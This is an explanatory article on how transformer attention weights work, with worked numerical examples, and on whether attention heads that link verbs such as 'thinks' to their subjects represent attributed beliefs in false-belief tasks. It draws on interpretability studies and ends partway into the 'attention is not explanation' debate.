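# Transformer attention weights and the representation of beliefs and mental states

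## How attention relates words, and what it would take to represent a belief

A transformer is a neural network in which the internal description of each word in a text draws on the descriptions of other words. Nearly all large language models, including the ones behind chatbots, are transformers. They connect words through an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much the word's description draws on each of the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. When Vaswani and colleagues plotted their model's attention, much of it seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentences.

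Suppose a model processes the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", and a plot of attention weights shows that "thinks" places a weight of 0.79 on "Sally" somewhere in the model. This weight may reflect only the grammatical relation between a verb and its subject, though it is easy to read as a link between a belief and the person who holds it. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model keeps track of what Sally thinks, or whether the model has any beliefs of its own. The answers to both questions depend on how the weight arises and on what "belief" means.

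### Tokens, layers and heads

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common words usually make a single token, while longer ones become several. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention inside one of Anthropic's Claude models, gives the example of "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability". The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. Attention alone ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector another vector that encodes the token's position.

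Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-3, the paper's example of a large transformer, has 96 such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every possible next token.

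The vector at the position of "thinks" starts as a description of that one word, but by the middle layers it may hold information about who is thinking, what they are thinking about, and what sort of story it is. The label "thinks" on a plot refers only to the input token, which can be a poor guide to the information the vector holds in later layers.

The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The original transformer had eight per layer. Levinstein, in *What's Going on Under the Hood of LLMs*, counts 9,216 across the 96 layers of an early ChatGPT model. Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer's heads can be treated as independent units, each adding its own contribution to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that in language models that generate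 text, a head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and writes the information it gathers into the current one.

### The attention formula, worked through

For each token, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query encodes what the token looks for, the key what other tokens can match it on, and the value what it passes on if they do. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, liken the key to an index entry, and the query to a question about the preceding text. With the queries of all tokens stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the head computes

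softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors have large entries in the same places. Dividing it by √d gives the attention score. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying the weights by V adds up the value vectors in those proportions.

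Suppose a text has three tokens: a start token, "Sally" and "thinks". Let d be 4 and the query of "thinks" be (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Attention score (÷ √4) | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| "Sally" | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.79 |
| "thinks" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |

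The exponentials add up to 25.52, and 20.09 is 79% of that. (The rounded weights add up to 1.01, the exact ones to 1.) A token can attend to itself, as "thinks" does here. A score three times as high produces a weight more than seven times as high because softmax exaggerates differences. This is also why the scores are scaled. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give more extreme scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and training slows because small changes to the parameters make almost no difference. Even in this small example, leaving out the division would raise Sally's weight from 0.79 to 0.96.

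The weights say how much to take from each token. What there is to take depends on the values. Give the start token the value (1, 1), "Sally" the value (4, 0) and "thinks" the value (0, 2); values need not be as long as keys, and two entries keep the arithmetic short. The head output at "thinks" is then

0.1065 × (1, 1) + 0.7870 × (4, 0) + 0.1065 × (0, 2) = (3.25, 0.32).

If only Sally's value changes, to (0, 4), the output becomes (0.11, 3.47), nearly the opposite of what it was. The weights are still 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, because values enter the formula only after softmax has produced the weights. If Sally's original value is restored and her key changes to (0, 0, 1, 0), all three scores equal 1, each weight becomes one third, and the output moves to (1.67, 1.00), even though all the values are the original ones.

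A similar change of value can easily happen in a real model. Earlier layers might write into the residual stream at "Sally" that she has left the room. If the head's value matrix picks up that information and its key matrix does not, the head sends different information to "thinks" with the same attention pattern (the full table of weights a head produces for a text). Elhage and colleagues call the choice of which tokens to move information from "completely separable" from the question of what information moves. They call the part of the head that chooses the source tokens the QK circuit, after queries and keys, and the part that reads and writes the information the OV circuit, after outputs and values. They also use this separation as a technique. They run the model once and record the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen, so that any remaining change must come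 through the values.

The independence holds within a head but not across layers, because a head in layer 10 computes its queries and keys from a residual stream to which the heads of layers 1 to 9 have already added their outputs. Changing a value in an early layer can therefore shift attention weights in later ones. A real model also has many more connections than one weight between two words. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that is small by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links feeding the prediction at the 101st token, one for each of the 8 sets of keys and values in each of 80 layers for each of 100 earlier tokens. Each link can carry a signal of 128 numbers.

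### Which way a verb can look

Models that generate text, such as OpenAI's GPT series, also restrict each token to attending to itself and the tokens before it. Without this rule, the model could learn to predict the next word by copying it from the input. Vaswani and colleagues enforced the rule in the generating half of their translation model by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which softmax converts to weights of exactly zero.

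In a GPT-style model, "thinks" can attend back to its subject, but "Sally" cannot attend forward to the verb. In BERT, built at Google by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018), every token can attend in both directions. They trained it to fill in tokens hidden at random in a text, a task for which the words on both sides are useful. For example, suppose the query of "Sally" is (0, 2, 2, 0) and the keys are those in the table. The scores for the start token, "Sally" and "thinks" are then 0, 1 and 2. In a BERT-style model, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so most of the attention from "Sally" goes to the verb. In a GPT-style model, the last score is dropped and the weights are 0.27, 0.73 and 0.

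In a GPT-style model, the residual stream at "Sally" is the same whether the next word is "thinks", "knows" or "kicks", because later tokens can't affect it. Anything the model computes from this sentence about Sally's state of mind must therefore be represented at the verb or a later token, including any later mention of her name. A BERT-style model could represent it at "Sally" itself. If one study finds attention from verb to subject in a GPT-style model and another finds attention from subject to verb in a BERT-style model, the attention patterns alone can't show whether the two studies found the same relation.

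### Four things that people call attention weights

Machine-learning researchers also use "weight" for any learned parameter of a network. Because of this, and because people use the term loosely, "attention weights" can refer to four different things.

| Quantity | In the worked example | Does it change with the text? | What follows from altering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 1, 3, 1 | Yes | Weights and head output change for this text |
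| Attention weights proper | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | Yes | Head output changes for this text |
| Query and key matrices | The parameters that produced (2, 0, 2, 0) and the three keys | No, they stay fixed after training | The head's attention pattern can change on every text |
| Head output | (3.25, 0.32) | Yes | Later layers receive something else, while this head's pattern stays as it was |

A token's attention weight depends on every token's score, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If we add a fourth token to the example, "Anne", with the same key as "Sally", the match between "thinks" and "Sally" still scores 3, but the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.79 to 0.44. A low weight can therefore mean either a poor match or a good match when other tokens also match well. Scores can also change without affecting the weights, as when the same amount is added to every score.

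Papers often use attention terms loosely. *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) calls the numbers after softmax "attention scores". *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) describes the heads of BERT as specialising "by learning appropriate attention weights", although training fixes the matrices and the weights are computed anew for each text. Readers who know the field can usually tell what is meant. Loose usage causes errors when a finding about one quantity is taken as a finding about another. If damage to the query and key matrices spoils a model's answers about beliefs, the attention patterns may have carried something that mattered for those answers, but it does not follow that any single weight encoded a belief. If a classifier can read a character's belief from head outputs, the values could have carried all of that information,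 and the attention weights might look the same for every belief. Head outputs are often called the head's "activations", which makes it easy to miss when they are being confused with attention weights.

The four quantities also differ in how easily people can read them. An attention pattern is a table that anyone can plot, but the content a head moves is a dense vector whose entries need not correspond to anything we can name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls this content the opaque half of attention and proposes redesigning models to make it legible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same division, in which queries and keys determine where information comes from and the OV circuit retrieves it. Because attention patterns are easier to read, people have often used them to draw conclusions that depend on the content moved.

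Attention weights are harder to interpret than they look. Levinstein observes that one can see what a head attends to in a given text and still not know the head's function. Luger and colleagues found a case where the attention plot was misleading because the weight depended on information not visible in the two tokens it connected. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" of "we've had a real laugh", a link that makes no sense as a relation between words. The passage was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambia-related information into the residual stream at that "a", and the later head tended to link places that did not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

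### Three senses of belief

"Belief" is at least as ambiguous. The sentence about the marble attributes a belief to Sally. To follow the story, a reader has to remember what Sally believes without believing it too, and a language model that answers questions about her has to do something that serves the same purpose. The model could represent Sally's belief correctly while having no beliefs of its own, much as a court transcript records what the witnesses thought.

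*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the standard philosophical view that a belief is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. One can also desire a proposition, or merely suppose it. Finding that the concepts "marble" and "basket" are active in a network therefore does not show that the model believes the marble is in the basket. The same concepts could be part of the thought that the marble is not in the basket, and either thought could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. Philosophers disagree about how much a system needs in order to count as a believer.

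Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional from occurrent beliefs. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and its counterpart in a neural network would lie in the learned parameters. An occurrent belief, or judgement, is active at a particular moment, and its counterpart would lie in the activations, the numbers computed for the current input. Attention weights in the strict sense are activations, so they could at most be part of a judgement in progress. They are poor candidates for a model's dispositional beliefs because they are computed anew for each text, although the matrices that produce them could contribute to such beliefs.

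Statisticians and engineers use "belief state" to mean a list of probabilities over the possible states of a process that can be observed only indirectly. If the marble must be in either the basket or the box, and the evidence favours the basket nine to one, the belief state is (0.9, 0.1), and new evidence changes it by Bayes' rule. Researchers use the term in this sense when they report that small transformers represent belief states. A belief state in this sense overlaps with what philosophers call credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, but a device can carry such probabilities without having what we would ordinarily call an opinion.

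Like the probabilities in a belief state, attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and Levinstein's description of each head as producing a probability distribution over tokens is mathematically right. But the weights are mixing proportions. The 0.79 in the worked example means that 79% of the output comes from Sally's value vector, not that there is a 79% chance that Sally is the one who thinks, or that anything else is the case. To connect the weights with probabilities in the statistical sense, someone has to show which hidden states they range over and that they change as the evidence requires.

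### Sally, Anne and the marble

To study attributed beliefs, researchers need cases in which the belief and the facts differ. Developmental psychologists worked out how to construct them in the early 1980s. Leslie (2000) describes the best-known version. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann (Anne in most versions) moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, she should look in the basket, because she missed the move and still believes the marble is there. Leslie (1994) reports that by about the age of four, children solve the problem by attributing a false belief to Sally. Psychologists call this kind of test a false-belief task, and they call the ability to explain and predict behaviour in terms of mental states theory of mind. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes how the psychologist Uta Frith and colleagues ran the test with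 dolls and found that most non-autistic four-year-olds and most children with Down syndrome passed.

The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the marble go into the box, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. Leslie adds that predicting where she will look also requires attributing a desire to her, since she goes to the basket only because she wants the marble. Asking where she *thinks* it is avoids that complication.

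Language models can take the same test in writing. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and asked the models what one of them believes a container holds. A right answer alone doesn't show that a model tracks beliefs. In the marble story, for example, a model that always named the first hiding place mentioned would pass, because that place is the basket. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the general point with a driver who has to collect the children from school by an unfamiliar route. A driver who arrives may have followed a map, but could also have got there by a habit of taking every right turn. To choose between such explanations, one has to look inside the car or the model.

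### Probes, interventions and three tests

Researchers look inside a model mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher might collect the vectors at the last token of a thousand stories and train a probe to distinguish stories in which Sally thinks the object is in the basket from those in which she thinks it is in the box. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the vectors contain the information. Yetman explains that probes are usually small because a powerful one might reach the answer through a computation that the model never performs. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

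In an intervention, researchers alter an internal quantity while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Prakash and colleagues use interchange interventions, in which they run the model on two texts and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. Yetman's main example of combining a probe with an intervention uses a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to read from the model's internal vectors which player held each square. They then altered the vectors to switch one square to the other player, and the model's predicted moves shifted to fit the altered board.

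Researchers can use these tools to test any internal quantity proposed as the representation of a belief for covariation, causal use and specificity.

The covariation test is whether the quantity varies with the belief. An attention weight passes if, over many stories, it falls on "basket" when Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and on "box" when she thinks it is in the box. It fails if it is the same whether or not Sally saw the move. The test is necessary but easy to pass. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no system uses them to represent anything. A quantity can also track the wrong property. Yetman cites an experiment by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which probes for truth on a version of Meta's LLaMA model sorted true statements from false ones with accuracies of 72% to 97%.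 On negated versions of the same statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples. Similarly, a quantity that seems to track Sally's belief may track the marble's location, or the last place mentioned, unless the stories include cases where these differ from what she believes.

The test for causal use is whether changing the quantity changes the model's answer. A head output passes if replacing it with the one from a story in which Sally watched the move switches the answer from "basket" to "box". It fails if the replacement makes no difference, even if a probe can read Sally's belief from it perfectly. *Use and usability* (2026) defends this requirement for the brain, on the grounds that information that never leaves one area plays no part in producing behaviour and so has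 no place in explaining it. The answer should also change in the predicted direction. Almost any sufficiently rough damage will make a model answer badly, so a wrong answer is much weaker evidence than a predicted switch from one place to the other. A null result doesn't establish that the quantity is unused, because networks often have several routes to the same answer. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at once, which would still burn if either cause were removed. The result also applies only to what was changed. Replacing a head's output leaves its attention weights untouched, so it cannot show that those weights matter.

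Yetman's own conditions for representation come close to combining covariation with causal use. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. None of these conditions requires that the model believe anything. In a false-belief task, the model misrepresents Sally's belief if its internal state represents her as believing the marble is in the box. This error is distinct from Sally's own mistake about where the marble is. An internal state that produces the model's error, and the wrong answer that follows, is better evidence of an attributed belief than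 a state that is merely absent when the model fails.

A state can meet all the other criteria and still have nothing in particular to do with minds, so specificity asks whether the quantity serves beliefs or anything with the same structure. The standard comparison is a task that Debbie Zaitchik devised for children in 1990. As The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes it, Sally puts a ball in a basket and photographs it there, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but a photograph has no mind. A head passes the test if disabling it makes the model's answers about what Sally thinks worse but doesn't affect its answers about the photograph. If both get equally worse, the head fails, though it might still represent something more general, such as what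 some source last recorded, with Sally and the photograph as two instances.

Specificity is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it depends on which comparisons were made. A head might pass the photograph test but still handle desires as well as beliefs, or every verb that takes a clause. Yetman describes a further check, due to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: after an intervention on one property, probes for other properties should still give roughly the same readings. If they don't, the intervention has altered more than intended. Work by Luger and colleagues suggests that narrow tests can easily mislead. They re-examined a head that earlier work had identified for its role in answering multiple-choice questions. None of the passages of ordinary text on which the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to pick out whatever content the model had already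 marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Researchers who tested it only on stories about Sally might well have mistaken it for a belief head.

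## Heads that link a verb to its subject

A head that attends from "thinks" to "Sally" may attend from every other verb to its subject too. Researchers have found heads of roughly this kind in transformers by comparing attention patterns with grammar, although nobody trained the models to have them.

### Scoring heads against grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT's "base" version. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training and predicts, for a given word, the other word that receives the most attention. They ran BERT on Wall Street Journal sentences annotated to show which other word each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb, and counted how often each head's prediction matched the annotation.

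A head could score well on this test by using position alone, since English subjects often come right before their verbs. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always pick the next word" or "always pick the word two places back".

| Relation | Example, in "Sally thinks Anne moved the marble" | Best head | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
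| Determiner to noun | "the" to "marble" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to verb | "marble" to "moved" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject to verb | "Sally" to "thinks" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb of a subordinate clause to the verb that governs it | "moved" to "thinks" | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The result for subjects is one of the weaker ones, only 13 points above a rule that always picks the next word. The same head was also the best at linking words such as "because" to the verb of the clause they introduce, so it did more than link verbs to subjects. A different head did much better than its baseline at linking the verb of a subordinate clause to the verb above it. In this example, that link connects what Sally thinks to the verb of thinking.

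For nearly all the relations Clark and colleagues list, the dependent word attended to the word it depends on. In BERT, "Sally" attends more strongly to "thinks" than "thinks" does to "Sally". Clark and colleagues suggest this is because a word depends on exactly one other word, while a verb can have several dependents. They also found that over half the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages. A head must put its weight somewhere even when no word is relevant, and changing the attention to this marker hardly affected BERT's output.

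Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, but Clark and colleagues were asking what information a model has learned. They consider it important to find a head that has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always use it.

### Subject heads in GPT-2

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can only attend to earlier words, so the link has to run from the verb back to the subject. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, Ryu and Lewis (2021) found a head that does this. They wanted to explain why people more easily overlook the wrong verb form in a sentence like "The key to the cabinets are rusty", where the plural "cabinets" comes between the subject and the verb. When a distracting noun matched the verb in number, the head's attention spread across the candidate nouns. The head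 therefore seems to match verbs with nouns partly by grammatical number.

Later work suggests that such heads normally arise from training on text. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a model whose single attention head learned to track subjects and verbs without direct supervision. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes several heads that attend strongly from the verb to its subject, and others that spread their attention over all the earlier words. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) still uses this measure, comparing attention from verbs to the correct noun and to the distractor in BERT-style models.

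Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, give a reason for caution about any such plot. They measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects grammatically related words. The highest-scoring head, at 42%, attended to the previous word, whatever it was. Neighbouring words in their corpus had a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so the head got its score without any sensitivity to grammar.

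They also found that, on average, 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently the default when no other token was relevant to a head. If the text given to GPT-2 begins "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", the first token is "Sally", so many heads will give "Sally" a strong weight from "thinks". Those heads would give "Yesterday" the same weight if the sentence began with that word.

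### Who served whom

In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared pairs of sentences such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served" and "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer served". The second describes an unlikely event, but the smallest GPT-2 model did not give "served" a lower probability there. Lee and colleagues used subject heads to investigate whether the model had mixed up the two people.

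To find out, they looked for the head with the greatest attention weight from the verb to the subject, then compared how much that head attended to the subject and to the object. They did this for GPT-2 small and for RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style model that had done much better on the task.

| Model | Sentence | Weight on subject | Weight on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Plausible | 0.53 | 0.18 |
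| GPT-2 small | Roles swapped | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa-large | Plausible | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa-large | Roles swapped | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Both heads favoured the subject, and swapping the roles made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models probably distinguish the roles but have trouble using that distinction to judge whether the verb fits.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each head was selected for its attention to subjects and then measured on the same sentences, so a preference for subjects was nearly guaranteed. In the swapped pairs, the subject also comes right before the verb, so a head that attends to the previous word would also attend to the subject. A second set of sentences partly addresses this problem. In "which illustrator the author had hired", "had" separates the subject from the verb, and the GPT-2 head's weight on the subject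 was still 0.51. This head also appears to be the one that Ryu and Lewis had found with different materials.

Another difficulty with using this head to explain GPT-2's failure is that GPT-2 computes the probability of "served" at the position of the word before it, so attention *from* "served" comes too late to affect that probability. Lee and colleagues' probes are more informative here because they read the vectors at the verb itself. In GPT-2 small, those probes did little better than chance at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so even the layers after the subject head held little usable information about whether the event made sense.

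The grammatical subject can also differ from the person who performs the action. In "The woman was given the milk by the man", the subject is the woman, but the man does the giving. For *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 sentences about giving in twelve constructions. For each BERT head, they took ten attention weights between the verb and the nouns in each sentence, and trained a classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

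Some heads passed this test. Because the classifier's only input was attention weights, this is direct evidence that the weights can vary with who does what, whatever the construction. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden vectors detected little of this information. The analysis needed attention in both directions, so the result covers only BERT. It also concerns giving, which is a visible action. Thinking is different because a person can think something without doing anything.

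### Verbs of thinking

No published study appears to have compared attention between subjects and mental-state verbs, such as "think", "believe" or "know", with attention between subjects and other verbs. Mental-state verbs surely occur in the Wall Street Journal sentences, but Clark and colleagues give one figure for the subjects of all verbs. Lee and colleagues' example contains the mental-state verb "forgot", with the restaurant owner as its subject, but they measured attention from "served".

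Existing research on verb classes inside these models doesn't settle what such a study would find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an internal feature that makes plural verb forms more likely as the next word. The feature promotes verbs of thinking, such as "think", "believe" and "know", together with verbs that don't require a mind, such as "contain", "occur" and "comprise". This finding is about the model's output, not its attention, but it makes ordinary grammar the sensible default explanation.

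*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows that attention can be tuned to a class of verbs. One component of a query matrix responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seem". Its response usually matters after words such as "it" and "there", and seldom after personal pronouns. A strong response changes the attention pattern only if an earlier token has a matching key. A similar component could single out verbs of thinking, but someone would have to look for it.

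### The comparison that is needed

The simplest experiment would compare attention to "Sally" from four kinds of verb, as in "Sally thinks", "Sally kicks", "Sally sees" and "Sally is said to". Kicking is physical, while thinking and seeing are mental. People can think something false, but in the ordinary sense they can see only what is there. In the last phrase, Sally is the grammatical subject, but someone else does the saying.

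The verb has to be the same distance from its subject in every sentence, or a previous-word head will produce a spurious difference. Adding "often" solves this, because "often thinks", "often kicks" and "often sees" all put the verb two places after "Sally", as in "is said". A few words should come before her name, so that it doesn't attract the default attention that goes to the first token. "Thinks" is much more common than "kicks", and a model may handle common words differently, so the experiment needs several verbs of each kind, with similar frequencies across the groups. It should record attention scores as well as weights, since competition from other tokens can lower a weight.

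In a GPT-style model, words after the verb cannot change the attention weight from the verb to its subject, so the test sentence can end at the verb. Later words can change that weight in a BERT-style model, which makes it harder to match test sentences because "thinks" and "kicks" rarely allow the same continuation.

| Result for a given head | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About the same weight on "Sally" for all four | The head finds grammatical subjects |
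| High for "thinks", "kicks" and "sees", low for "is said to" | It finds the person who does or undergoes what the verb describes |
| High for "thinks" and "sees", low for the others | It finds people with mental states, perception included |
| High for "thinks" and "is said to", low for the others | It responds to reports whose content may be false |
| High for "thinks" alone | It may be specific to verbs of thinking |

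Sentence structure could explain even the last result. "Thinks" usually introduces a clause, as in "Sally thinks that Anne left", but so does "ensures", which describes what Sally brings about rather than what she believes. A head that treats the two verbs alike is probably responding to this shared structure.

Another comparison could separate the verb's subject from the person who has the mental state. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) lists verbs whose subject has the feeling, such as "fear" and "trust", and others whose object has it, such as "frighten" and "amaze". Sally feels the fear in "the boy that Sally fears", but the boy feels it in "the boy that Sally frightens". Sally is the subject of both verbs, and both people come before the verb, so even GPT-2 can attend to either. A subject head should favour "Sally" in both phrases. If a head moved its weight to "boy" when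 the verb changed to "frightens", that would be much better evidence that it tracks who has the mental state.

### Animacy and emotion

Two studies from 2026 come closer to mental properties, though neither is about belief. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that distinguish living agents from lifeless causes. A person, such as a doctor, is a likely continuation of "The victim was examined by the", while something lifeless is more likely after "The victim was blinded by the". The sentences have the same grammar, so a difference in the model's predictions must come from the meaning of the verb.

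In all four models they tested, Punzo and colleagues found a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for most of the behaviour. The feed-forward networks mattered most. The plotted attention patterns of the most important heads looked very similar for the two kinds of sentence. They infer that the difference lies mainly in the information the heads read, and that where the heads attend changes little. They based this on inspecting the plots, so they could have missed small differences in the weights.

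The study separates meaning from grammar, but the meaning it tests is whether a person or a thing is the more likely cause. A doctor differs from a bright light in many ways besides having a mind. The circuits were also specific to the task. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the type of noun to be predicted, the full models still chose correctly in 84% to 94% of cases, but the circuits did so in only 5% to 52%.

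Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, found a larger role for attention. They used pairs of texts such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and "I received a rotten cake. I feel". They copied one head's output at the last token from the first text into a run on the second and checked whether the predicted emotion moved towards the first text's. After further selection on ordinary dialogues, they kept 4 heads in Gemma 3, 10 in Qwen3 and 20 in Llama 3.

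They then intervened on attention directly by raising the selected heads' scores for the content words those heads already attended to most. On a test of recognising emotions in conversations, Gemma 3's score rose from 52.3 to 59.9 out of 100. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it to 45.6 on average. Changing where the selected heads attend therefore changes the model's answers, which is evidence that the attention weights themselves have a causal role.

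It is less clear whether the selected heads are specific to emotion. They favoured words from a dictionary of emotional vocabulary at about 1.4 to 1.6 times the chance rate, but words such as "delicious" and "rotten" describe the cake rather than anyone's feelings. A head that finds words of praise and complaint would do well on these texts even if it had nothing to do with feelings, and Tang and colleagues did not test the heads on tasks unrelated to emotion. The person with the feeling is also always "I" in their pairs, so the pairs don't test whether the heads can link a feeling to the right person. A text in which Anne gets the rotten cake and Sally the delicious one would test that.

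### Who thinks, and what

Suppose that a head attended to "Sally" from "thinks" and from no other kind of verb. Its weight would identify the thinker. In a GPT-style model, the weight would be the same whether the sentence continued "the marble is in the basket" or "the marble is in the box". Earlier parts of the story could affect the weight, since the vectors at "Sally" and "thinks" may already hold information about what she saw, but an experiment would have to show whether they do. In a BERT-style model, later words can affect the weight too, but an experiment would again have to show whether they do.

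The attention weight from a verb to its subject also doesn't show whether the subject's belief is true. In "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", that depends on where the marble is, which a model has to get from some other part of the text. "Sally knows the marble is in the basket" implies that the marble is there, but a head that finds the subject could put the same weight on "Sally" in both sentences. The word "thinks" can change a model's answers about beliefs, but not necessarily through the verb's attention to its subject.

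In "Sally thinks Anne moved the marble", one head could connect "Sally" with "thinks" and another could connect "thinks" with "moved". Together, these links would relate Sally to a thought, which the first link alone would not do. The same two links would also be present in "Sally doubts Anne moved the marble", where Sally's attitude is nearly the opposite.

One could reply that this asks too much of a single head. On the standard view that Chalmers describes, a believer stands in the attitude of belief to a proposition, so representing a belief requires identifying the believer. If a model reads "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but Anne thinks it is in the box" and keeps both locations but loses track of who holds which view, it cannot predict where Anne will look. A subject head could supply the missing information, even if it also links verbs like "kick" to their subjects.

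The reply is right about what a representation of belief requires, but it does not establish that this head provides it. A model might match people with their beliefs by some other route, for example when a later question mentions Anne by name. To settle this, a researcher could take the sentence about Sally and Anne, move the head's weight at the second "thinks" from "Anne" to "Sally", and ask the model who thinks the marble is in the box. If the answer changed to Sally, the head would play a causal role in attributing the belief. Making the same change at "kicks", in a sentence about who kicked what, would show whether that role is specific to belief.

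## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output, and much of the argument concerned what happens when someone changes the weights. At the time, researchers commonly plotted the weights over a text as a heat map, with darker shading for heavier weights, and treated the darkest words as the model's reasons for its answer.

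### Different weights, the same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state as it goes. A single attention layer then gave each word one weight, averaged the hidden states using those weights and passed the result to an output layer. Jain and Wallace trained these models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital notes, to answer questions about texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

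If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. One is the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word. Another is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared how the weights and these measures rank the words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average agreement between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08, for telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, to 0.47, for hospital notes of patients without diabetes. Agreement between weights and the deletion measure was similarly weak. The gradient and deletion measures usually agreed more with each other than with the weights.

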